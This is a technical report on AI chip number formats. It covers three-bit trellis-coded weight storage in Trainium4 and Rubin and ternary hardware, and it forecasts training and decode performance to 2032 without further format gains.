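Multiplying a ternary weight by a four-bit activation would take only six bits of input, two for the weight and four for the activation. BitNet v2 made four-bit activations possible for models with very short weights, so this combination is the one to test against FP4. For a fair comparison, the two circuits would need the same manufacturing process, area and memory, and would need to run models of equal quality.

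### Why phones and data centers may choose differently

A phone usually serves one user, so it spends most of decode reading weights, and its memory limits which models it can run. According to *Bonsai 27B*, the model's ternary weights take about 1.71 bits each, including their scales. The model takes about 5.9 GB in this format. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per weight, it would take 15.2 GB, which is more than most phones can spare.

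Ternary storage alone provides this saving. But a phone also has a small battery and little cooling, so even a 1.5-fold gain in energy efficiency may justify a ternary circuit. The circuit's area matters less if the phone maker plans to run one built-in model for most tasks and can have it trained to suit the chip.

Data-center operators serve many users at once, so they gain less from shorter weights and more from faster arithmetic. Their chips already have fast FP4 units, so a ternary unit would have to outperform those, not the FP16 and INT8 units in most published comparisons. It would also sit idle whenever a customer ran a model that needed four-bit weights. The largest models available today are not ternary, and NVIDIA's cuts to INT8 suggest that it removes little-used circuits from its chips.

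## Storing weights below four bits while multiplying at higher precision

A chip maker can benefit from very short weights without adding a ternary unit. The chip stores compressed weights in memory and expands them just before multiplication, so its ordinary multipliers can still run every customer's model. Amazon has designed a circuit for this into Trainium4, and NVIDIA's Rubin has a simpler one. Both chips can store a weight in three bits and expand it to an eight-bit number.

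### Trainium4's decoder, step by step

Trainium chips multiply matrices in a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate cells. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and then streams activations past them. Amazon put the decoder for Balın's trellis code, CPTC, on the path that carries weights into the grid. The decoder expands each weight once per load, however many activations use it.

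In this example, each weight takes three bits, the state (the latest 16 bits of the compressed stream) is the number 1,000, and the next three bits are 010.

1. The decoder shifts the state right by three places and puts the new bits at the top. The state becomes 0100000001111101, or 16,509.
2. It multiplies the state by two constants and keeps the last 16 bits of each product. For three-bit weights the constants are 29,812 and 43,805, which give 56,484 and 52,521.
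3. It takes the top six bits of each result, 55 and 51.
4. It adds them, which gives 106.
5. It looks up the sum in a table with positions 0 to 126. The upper half mirrors the lower half with the opposite sign, so 64 one-byte entries are enough. For 106, the decoder reads entry 20 and flips its sign.

The result is a weight of about 1.6 standard deviations. The other seven possible codes would have led to other values:

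| Next three bits | Sum | Approximate weight, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 34 | −1.0 |
| 011 | 50 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 58 | −0.2 |
| 101 | 66 | 0.1 |
| 110 | 74 | 0.4 |
| 111 | 82 | 0.7 |
| 000 | 90 | 1.0 |
| 010 | 106 | 1.6 |

These weights follow from Balın's rule for initially filling the table, before he refines the entries on sample data. The eight available values change with the state, unlike those of an ordinary three-bit format, which are fixed.

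Each table entry is a floating-point number in E2M5, which is FP4 with four more mantissa bits. Joint coding works only if the decoded values are finer than the codes. Balın proves that if the table for K-bit codes held only K-bit integers, no trellis code could match the best format that rounds each weight separately. Trellis codes therefore don't help a designer who wants to multiply weights in as few bits as they are stored in. With integers two bits longer than the codes, the loss is at most 0.03 effective bits compared with a much finer table, so two-bit codes would suit a four-bit multiplier and three-bit codes a five-bit one.

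### Eight weights per cycle at any width

Two 16-bit multiplications per weight would take up a lot of area next to multipliers built for four-bit numbers, so the hardware takes a shortcut. At three bits per weight, neighbouring states share 13 of their 16 bits. The decoder can therefore get the product for one state from the product for the next:

x_t = (2^K × x_(t+1) + a × c_t) mod 2^16,

where x is the product, a is the constant, K is the number of bits per weight and c_t is the K bits by which the earlier state differs. In the example, the low three bits of 1,000 are zero, so its first product is 8 × 56,484 mod 65,536, or 58,656. This replaces each 16-by-16-bit multiplier with one of 16 by 6 bits, which is about three eighths of the size.

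Balın calls the decoders' area a negligible fraction of the grid's but gives no figure. The claim is plausible because the decoders sit at the edge of the grid. On-chip memory feeds the grid through 128 parallel lanes, and each lane decodes eight weights per clock cycle. If Trainium4 keeps the 128-by-128 grid of its predecessor, it would have 1,024 decoders for 16,384 cells.

The number of weights per cycle also determines how much speed the short codes can add. A lane produces eight weights per cycle, whether their codes are four bits long and fill the 32-bit word it reads or two bits long and fill half of it. Codes of one to four bits therefore all run at the chip's FP4 rate. Eight codes of five or six bits don't fit in one word, so the chip pairs up lanes and decodes at the FP8 rate. Going from four bits to three, two or one reduces the weights' memory use and traffic but doesn't increase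 the arithmetic rate.

Software sets the table and the constants separately for each matrix, so a model's sensitive layers could use five or six bits and the rest three. The decoder can also reproduce any ordinary format of up to six bits. If software sets one constant to zero and chooses a suitable table, two-bit codes can represent −1, 0 and +1. Trainium4 could therefore store a ternary model in two bits per weight plus scales, although it would multiply the weights no faster than FP4 weights.

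Fixed-length codes use the same number of bits for every weight, so the chip can calculate where each one starts. Arithmetic coding, the technique Dally named for going below four bits, uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. This can lower the average number of bits per weight, but a chip can't easily start decoding in the middle of the stream.

Amazon's engineers have closed timing on the design, meaning their analysis shows that every signal arrives within its clock cycle. They have also formally verified the decoder's logic, and Balın describes the chip as ready for production. He reports no measurements from a manufactured chip, and Trainium4 is not due until the second half of 2027.

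### Lookup tables in Trainium3 and Rubin

Trainium3 already has a simpler version of the idea. It converts four-bit MXFP4 numbers to eight-bit ones before multiplying them, so it multiplies FP4 no faster than FP8. Programmers can choose which value each of the 16 codes stands for. A better choice can make four-bit weights more accurate, but each code still takes four bits.

According to Balın, who cites NVIDIA's manual for PTX, the low-level instruction language of its GPUs, Rubin's matrix instruction can read one operand as three-bit indices into a table of eight FP8 values. Each slice of eight columns has its own table. If the weights in a slice follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a good table would be ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.375 and ±2.25. Ternary weights would use three of the eight entries, for −1, 0 and +1. A table takes 64 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight if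 256 weights share it and almost nothing if thousands do.

In this mode, only one operand can use the table, so the activations need an ordinary format. The table also decodes each weight separately, so its squared error on Gaussian data is about twice that of a three-bit trellis code.

Balın gives no rate for the mode. Because the table holds FP8 values, the mode most likely runs at Rubin's FP8 rate, which is half its NVFP4 rate. Blackwell runs at its FP8 rate when one operand has four bits and the other has eight. If Rubin does the same, its arithmetic will be slower with three-bit weights than with NVFP4 weights.

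NVIDIA has so far given the mode little publicity. Its *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026) for a July preview mention "some Rubin capabilities" among the new instructions and forbid developers to publish performance data from the preview. *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* lists Rubin support and a new number type called TI16 among the new features of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix-multiplication library, but no three-bit table. Developers who want to use the table may therefore have to write their own low-level routines. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* described Rubin support in that release as a preview, and in November NVIDIA announced general availability with CUDA 13.5.

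### Decoding in software

Existing processors can run Balın's decoder in software, which shows how much the dedicated circuit helps. He timed the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B for a single user, using trellis-coded weights and then INT4 weights. On GPUs, the two routines differed only in decoding. The table gives the speed with trellis-coded weights relative to INT4, so a figure above 1 means the trellis-coded weights were faster.

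| Processor | Four-bit codes | Three-bit codes | Two-bit codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40S | 0.98 | n/a | n/a |
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.62 | n/a | n/a |
| AMD server CPU, 64 cores | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Amazon Graviton5 CPU, 96 cores | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| If only memory traffic mattered | 1.0 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

On the L40S, memory is slow enough that the chip can decode one batch of weights while it waits for the next. The H100 has about four times the bandwidth, so its memory delivers encoded weights faster than its general-purpose integer circuits can decode them. Those circuits ran at 78% to 83% of their peak. Generating a token took 3.40 milliseconds with trellis-coded weights and 2.11 milliseconds with INT4. On a very large matrix, the trellis version ran at 0.48 times the speed of INT4.

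Shorter codes would not help the H100 much, because the decoder does the same arithmetic for each weight regardless of code width. This is clearest on the Graviton5, where the three-bit version reads a quarter fewer bytes than INT4 but runs 9% slower.

A different decoder recovers some of the speed. Balın's fastest version for the H100 shortens the state to ten bits and looks up the weight in a table of 1,024 entries. It keeps 32 copies of this table in fast memory so that parallel threads don't have to wait for each other. This version ran at 0.79 times the INT4 speed, with slightly less accurate weights. The speed problem also affects QTIP, a trellis code that predates CPTC. Its released software took 3.2 milliseconds per token on the H100.

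Faster memory makes decoding weights in software less attractive unless the integer circuits speed up at the same pace. On the H100, trellis-coded weights ran 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit weights but slower than INT4. A data-center chip therefore needs a hardware decoder to generate tokens faster by storing weights in fewer bits.

These timings cover only decoding and multiplication. Balın rotates the weights before encoding them, so a full model also has to rotate the activations before each layer and the results after it. Trainium4 will also have to do this unless further work makes the code accurate without rotation.

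### The gain from 4.5 bits to three

Storing weights at 3 bits each instead of NVFP4's 4.5 cuts weight traffic by a third, so a chip that spends all its time reading weights generates text 1.5 times as fast.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 39.4 GB at 4.5 bits per weight and 26.3 GB at three. In practice the accelerator also reads caches, so the next table adds different amounts of cache traffic per user for each generated token.

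| Cache data read per step | Total with 4.5-bit weights | Total with three-bit weights | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 GB | 26.3 GB | 1.50-fold |
| 10 GB | 49.4 GB | 36.3 GB | 1.36-fold |
| 40 GB | 79.4 GB | 66.3 GB | 1.20-fold |
| 160 GB | 199.4 GB | 186.3 GB | 1.07-fold |

A lightly loaded chip handling short conversations comes close to the first row, while a busy server handling long ones may be nearer the last. Leaving embeddings or other layers in 16 bits would lower every figure in the last column.

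Arithmetic sets a second limit. Suppose a chip with NVFP4 weights can process 600 tokens together before arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. The table below gives times as multiples of the time needed to read the NVFP4 weights once, leaving out caches. The third column assumes the chip multiplies the three-bit weights at the FP4 rate, as on Trainium4, and the fourth assumes the FP8 rate, as seems likely on Rubin.

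| Tokens processed together | NVFP4 | Three bits, FP4 rate | Three bits, FP8 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,048 (a long prompt) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

When multiplication runs at the FP4 rate, three-bit storage is never slower, but it stops helping once the batch is large. At the FP8 rate, it is faster only up to 300 tokens and takes twice as long on a long prompt. An operator might then use three-bit weights only on chips that handle decode and keep NVFP4 on chips that handle prefill.

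Three-bit storage also saves capacity. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Amazon's new open model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. All its weights would fill 619 GB at 4.5 bits each and 413 GB at three, so three-bit storage would free 206 GB.

However, three-bit CPTC is less accurate than NVFP4, with nearly twice the squared error on Gaussian data. A developer could use the decoder with four-bit codes, which have about half of NVFP4's error and still take 11% fewer bytes than NVFP4. Amazon's publicity for Trainium4 is about getting more out of four bits, so the company may expect this use to be the most common.

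### Whether this continues the reduction in precision

Storing weights below four bits brings no gain in multiplications per second, the measure chip makers have used for their past gains. Each shorter format in Dally's breakdown raised that rate, but Trainium4's peak rate is the same with one-bit weights as with four-bit ones. The multipliers also handle more precise numbers than they do with FP4 weights, since a decoded weight has five mantissa bits and an FP4 weight has one.

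Earlier reductions in bit width could speed up prefill, large batches and single-user requests, but storing weights in three bits instead of 4.5 helps only while the chip is waiting for them to load.

For someone paying for generated text, it matters less whether a speedup comes from narrower storage or faster multipliers. Reasoning models spend most of their time in decode, where a speedup of 1.2 to 1.5 times is equally valuable from either source. That speedup is also about as large as the most a four-bit chip could gain in energy efficiency by removing its multipliers, and it leaves the rest of the chip almost unchanged. Storage width is therefore still falling in ways that can benefit customers, although arithmetic width on these two chips has stopped at four bits.

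## Performance forecasts without further gains from number formats

No announced chip has a published multiplication rate for formats shorter than FP4. A forecast that extrapolates from past growth in arithmetic speed therefore needs a version with no further gains from formats. According to Dally's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, NVIDIA's GPUs became 5,000 times as fast in 12 years, or 2.03 times as fast each year. Dividing by the 32-fold gain from formats leaves a 156-fold increase, or 1.52-fold a year. Over six years, the full rate compounds to 71-fold and the reduced rate to 12.5-fold.

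### What the subtraction assumes

The forecast depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to number formats. If each of the three halvings from 32 bits to four had only doubled the speed, formats would account for a factor of eight, and the remaining causes would produce a 25-fold gain in six years.

It also assumes that every other source of improvement will continue at its past average rate. That cannot be true of complex instructions, which brought a gain of about 13-fold by removing overhead, because little of that overhead is left.

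| Causes that continue | Gain per year | Gain in six years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.03-fold | 71-fold |
| All except formats, counted as 8-fold | 1.71-fold | 25-fold |
| All except formats, counted as 32-fold | 1.52-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Manufacturing, sparsity and more dies | 1.23-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Manufacturing alone | 1.10-fold | 1.7-fold |

The last two rows are probably too low, because Dally's list leaves out some causes, such as higher power use. Measured rates give a better idea of the remainder. From Volta to Rubin, the 16-bit rate of NVIDIA's tensor cores rose 32-fold in nine years, or 47% a year. Both chips have matrix instructions and the format is the same, so this figure excludes the two largest one-off gains. At that pace, speed would rise tenfold in six years. This is close to the 12.5-fold estimate above, but the match is partly a coincidence, since that estimate includes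 the gain from instructions and leaves out the gain from power.

### Comparing chips at one format

Many published comparisons of chip generations count the gain from a shorter number format as a gain in chip speed. Comparing the H100's dense FP8 rate of 2 petaFLOPS with the B200's sparse FP4 rate of 20 gives a tenfold gain. The gain is fivefold with dense rates for both chips, still in different formats, and 2.5-fold with dense FP8 rates for both. The B200 is a package of two dies, so each die is only 1.25 times as fast as an H100. Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting two dies as one GPU.

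The same corrections change the gain from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin:

| Comparison | Blackwell Ultra (petaFLOPS) | Rubin (petaFLOPS) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 against dense NVFP4 | 5 | 35 | 7-fold |
| Dense NVFP4 against sparse NVFP4 | 15 | 50 | 3.3-fold |
| FP8, both dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5-fold |
| NVFP4, both dense | 15 | 35 | 2.3-fold |
| BF16, both dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6-fold |

Even at a fixed format, the gain ranges from 1.6-fold to 3.5-fold, because NVIDIA divided the chip area among formats differently in each generation. A forecast should therefore use the format the work will run in.

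Comparing chips at different number formats also exaggerates how much faster arithmetic speed has grown than memory bandwidth. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, puts the growth from the A100 to Rubin at 56-fold or more for low-precision arithmetic and 11-fold for memory bandwidth. The 56 matches the ratio of Rubin's four-bit rate to the A100's eight-bit rate. Comparing four-bit rates on both chips halves it to 28. 16-bit arithmetic grew 12.8-fold, only slightly faster than bandwidth.

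### Published trends at fixed precision

The research group Epoch AI tracks the speed of AI chips at a fixed precision. Speed at 16 bits grows by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and speed at 32 bits grows at a similar pace. The group treats gains from tensor cores and shorter formats as additional to this growth.

The data behind the 16-bit series mix two kinds of rate. They use the rate of ordinary circuits for the H100, 130 trillion operations per second, but the tensor-core rate for the B200, 2,200 trillion. The series therefore shows a 17-fold jump in one generation, although tensor-core rates rose only 2.2-fold. The effect on the long-run trend seems small, because the ordinary-circuit rate grew by about a third each year from the P100 in 2016 to the H100. In Epoch AI's separate tensor-core data, rates grew 44% a year per package and 33% per die from Volta to Blackwell Ultra.

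| Measure | How it treats formats | Growth per year | Six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's chart | Shortest usable format on each chip, with sparsity | 103% | 71-fold |
| Epoch AI, performance per dollar | Operations multiplied by bit width | 49% | 11-fold |
| Rahman, performance per watt | 16 bits throughout | 40% | 7.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, performance per chip | 16 bits throughout | 36% | 6.3-fold |
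| Epoch AI, raw operations | Without tensor cores or shorter formats | about 20% | 3-fold |

The energy figure comes from Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. It may matter most to an operator whose site has a fixed power supply, because a faster chip that uses proportionally more power doesn't increase the site's total computing capacity.

The figure for performance per dollar covers purchases from 2023 to 2025, in constant dollars. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to between six-fold and 21-fold in six years. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

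Multiplying operations per second by bit width removes the gain from number formats only if halving the width exactly doubles the speed. Blackwell Ultra does 2.5 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit BF16, or 40 quadrillion bit-operations per second. In 4-bit NVFP4, it does 15 quadrillion operations per second, or 60 quadrillion bit-operations per second, which is 1.5 times the BF16 figure.

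Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that the combined eight-bit computing capacity of many chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. This figure uses a fixed format, so a forecaster should not subtract gains from format changes. Most of the growth comes from companies buying more chips. Capacity for serving AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Agent-serving capacity per unit of eight-bit computing capacity therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

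### Dettmers's case that the one-off gains are nearly used up

Tim Dettmers developed QLoRA, a widely used method for fine-tuning quantized models. In August 2024 he moved to coding agents, partly because he thought quantization research was reaching diminishing returns (Dettmers 2026, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*). In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he extends this view to chips.

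Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that later gains came from features a designer can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, eight-bit numbers and four-bit numbers. Any further change to formats would either save memory but slow arithmetic, or speed up arithmetic but use more memory. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

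Dettmers's history largely agrees with Dally's, in which formats and instructions account for about 70% of the doublings, but the claim about cost is too strong. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 delivers 3.6 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the A100 did in late 2023. Removing the GB300's extra gain from NVFP4 leaves a factor of 2.4. The A100 already had tensor cores, 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory, so little on Dettmers's list can explain the remainder. But the two chips came out five years apart, so the improvement is a little under 20% a year, which is much closer to what he describes than to a doubling every year.

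The trade-off he predicts has also appeared in hardware. Rubin probably runs three-bit weights at half its NVFP4 rate, and Trainium4's decoder does not speed up arithmetic.

Dettmers believes number formats will bring no further gains, based on his own earlier work identifying the best data types and block sizes. That work covered models rounded after training. Liu and colleagues later trained two-bit and three-bit models in the short format, and these beat four-bit models that took up the same amount of memory. The best format can therefore change, at least for weights.

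### Dally's remaining sources of speed

In his 2023 slides, Dally lists possible sources of further performance gains, including smaller and logarithmic numbers, more sparsity, less data movement, better circuits for memory and communication, and further progress in manufacturing. In the 2026 lecture, he said there was "still room for a bunch of doublings" after FP4.

A logarithmic format stores only a sign and an exponent, but the exponent can have a fractional part. To multiply two numbers, the chip adds their exponents, so 2^0.75 times 2^0.5 is 2^1.25. Addition is harder, because the sum of two powers of two is usually not a power that the format can represent.

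Dally's solution is to sort the products by the fractional part of their exponents. Suppose the products are 2^1.25, 2^3.25 and 2^2.5. The chip adds 2^1 and 2^3 in the bin for 0.25, and puts 2^2 in the bin for 0.5. At the end it multiplies the first bin's total, 10, by 2^0.25 and the second bin's total, 4, by 2^0.5, and adds the results to get about 17.5. With thousands of products, those few final multiplications take hardly any energy.

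In Dally's example with four bits for the magnitude, the largest relative error is 9% for logarithmic numbers and 13% for floating point. Each extra bit halves the relative error, so this advantage is worth about half a bit. The energy saving is at most the 1.25-fold estimated earlier for a four-bit chip without multipliers. Dally says logarithmic numbers have had little commercial success because floating point is almost as good.

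Sparsity could provide a larger gain, but progress has been slow. Dally and a colleague published their pruning method in 2015, and he then spent four or five years looking for a version that suited hardware. That version keeps two nonzero weights in every four, which doubles the peak rate. Keeping one in four would double it again, if models could tolerate the loss. Sparse inputs already contribute to one of the best-known results for low-bit hardware, the 95.6 trillion operations per joule that NVIDIA's test chip reached with half of its input values at zero.

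In a research accelerator described in Dally's slides, arithmetic and its data path use 47% of the energy, and buffers and data movement use the other 53%. Circuit improvements that halved the energy for arithmetic and its data path would make the accelerator 1.31 times as efficient. Halving the rest would make it 1.36 times as efficient, and halving both would double its efficiency.

Combining these gains gives a rough forecast. Halving all of that energy within six years would give a factor of 2, manufacturing improvements at their past pace would give 1.7, and another doubling from sparsity would give 2. Multiplied together, these factors give a 6.9-fold gain, or 38% a year, without any shorter format. If nearly everything on Dally's list works out, the past fixed-precision trend would continue, but the gain would fall far short of 71-fold.

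Dally's own benchmark for success implies a similar rate. Asked whether computing could grow as much in the next decade as in the last, he answered that NVIDIA would achieve this if it kept doubling performance with every GPU generation. Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin appeared two years apart, so doubling at that pace would give an eightfold gain in six years.

### Packaging, memory and specialized chips

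Putting more dies in a package can, in theory, raise the arithmetic rate per GPU almost without limit. A package with four dies can do twice as much arithmetic as one with two, but it needs about twice the silicon and power. Unless placing the dies closer together saves energy, the buyer gets little more arithmetic per dollar or per watt.

More memory bandwidth speeds up decode, but estimates of how fast bandwidth grows vary widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found in 2023 that it doubled every 4.1 years, which is 2.8-fold growth in six years. If Wing VC's figure is right, the bandwidth of NVIDIA's top chips has grown much faster, 11-fold in the six years from the A100 to Rubin, or 49% a year.

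The change of number format also contributes less to decode speed than to peak arithmetic. Moving from 16-bit weights on the A100 to NVFP4 weights on Rubin would increase the number of weights read per byte by a factor of 3.6. Combined with the 11-fold increase in bandwidth, this would allow 39 times as many weights to be read per second. Bandwidth alone would still have given a considerable 11-fold increase.

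Memory on the processor itself can be much faster than separate memory stacks. Groq's chips use it instead and can move 150 TB per second, about 15 times as much as a B200, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. Three-bit weights, by comparison, speed up decode at most 1.5-fold. On-chip memory also saves energy. In Dally's figures for an older process, reading a 32-bit word takes 5 picojoules from a small local memory, 50 from a large memory on the chip and 640 from external memory.

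But this memory takes up far more silicon per bit, so a large model needs many chips, and communication between them can limit speed. The 15-fold advantage therefore applies to bandwidth and does not predict cost per token. It does show that fast responses depend much more on memory than on formats. Dally wants to raise generation speed for a single user from about 250 tokens per second on Blackwell to between 2,500 and 5,000. Even one-bit weights with scales, at a third of NVFP4's size, could contribute at most a factor of three to that increase.

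Specialized chips also look cheaper in Epoch AI's data. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB300. However, Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at its selling price, so much of the difference may be NVIDIA's profit margin. A lower margin could give buyers a one-time gain in performance per dollar.

### What wider use of FP4 can still add

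Gains from existing formats would continue for a while after new formats stopped arriving. Thinking Machines Lab used FP4 only in some forward passes of Inkling 2 Small, and most published models keep attention or other sensitive parts in 8 or 16 bits. Peak rates already include the benefit of FP4, but much of the computation does not yet use it.

The parts of a model that stay in wider formats can take up a much larger share of the running time than of the operations. This would happen if Rubin did 90% of a model's operations in NVFP4 and 10% in BF16, and reached its dense peak rate in both.

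| Set-up | Average rate (petaFLOPS) | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% NVFP4, 10% BF16 | 19.7 | n/a |
| The same, with the four-bit part twice as fast | 26.4 | 1.34-fold |
| 90% NVFP4, 10% FP8 | 31.8 | 1.61-fold |
| All NVFP4 | 35 | 1.77-fold |

The last tenth of the operations takes about half the time. Moving it to FP8, which has existed since Hopper, would save more time than inventing a format twice as fast as NVFP4 for the other nine tenths. Real gains would be smaller, because chips also wait for memory and communication, and some operations may need 16 bits to stay accurate.

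Low utilization leaves more room for speedups. A week after Dettmers's essay, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarized a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu estimated that leading training runs use about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate and that serving models often uses less than 10%. He argued that better software and training in FP4 could put much of the rest to use. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double training speed, the same gain that a format with twice the peak rate could give if all the work used it.

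Software has brought gains of this size before. Dally reports that the H100 became 2.5 to 3 times as fast between two rounds of MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, through six months of software tuning alone. This was just after launch, when the code was immature. His 2023 slides show a slower gain for training, with the older A100 becoming up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years.

Software has less room to improve serving than the low utilization figure implies. Decode leaves most multipliers idle, and software can't put them to use without larger batches or fewer bytes per token. Fu's argument is therefore strongest for training and prefill, where arithmetic more often limits speed.

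### Scenarios for training and inference to 2032

Training and inference need separate forecasts because different parts of the chip limit them. The scenarios below estimate the gain per GPU package over six years, starting from Rubin and without assuming arithmetic below four bits.

For training, the slow case uses the 20% annual growth in raw operations, the middle case the 36% trend at 16 bits, and the fast case the 47% growth from Volta to Rubin. The factors for wider use of FP4 and better utilization are illustrative, but the one in the fast case is close to the 1.77-fold gain in the Rubin example.

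| Training | Fixed-format gain | Wider FP4 use and utilization | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3-fold | none | 3-fold | 20% |
| Middle | 6.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 9.5-fold | 46% |
| Fast | 10-fold | 2-fold | 20-fold | 65% |

The slow and fast cases for decode use the two estimates of bandwidth growth, and the middle case lies between them. These forecasts include three-bit storage because it doesn't need narrower multipliers. Its effect ranges from no gain to a 1.5-fold gain, which a chip would get if it spent all its time reading weights.

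| Decode | Bandwidth gain | Shorter storage | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.8-fold | none | 2.8-fold | 18% |
| Middle | 5.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 6.6-fold | 37% |
| Fast | 11-fold | 1.5-fold | 16.5-fold | 60% |

Prefill should follow the training table more closely, although it has less to gain from FP4 if the served model already uses four-bit activations. New model designs could change the forecasts in either table, for example by shrinking the cache as DeepSeek did.

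All six totals are well below 71-fold, so anyone who extends Dally's curve to 2032 assumes either new formats or another one-off gain of similar size. A two-bit format could close only part of the gap. If it doubled the speed of work that took half of the training time, the middle case would rise from 9.5-fold to 12.7-fold.

Forecasts of the world's total computing capacity are less sensitive to the loss of gains from number formats. If Epoch AI's measure of eight-bit capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise about 310-fold in six years. If growth in performance per chip fell from 36% to 20% a year while chip purchases kept growing at the same rate, the total would still rise about 150-fold. Whether companies could sustain that growth in purchases for six years is a larger source of uncertainty than the next number format.
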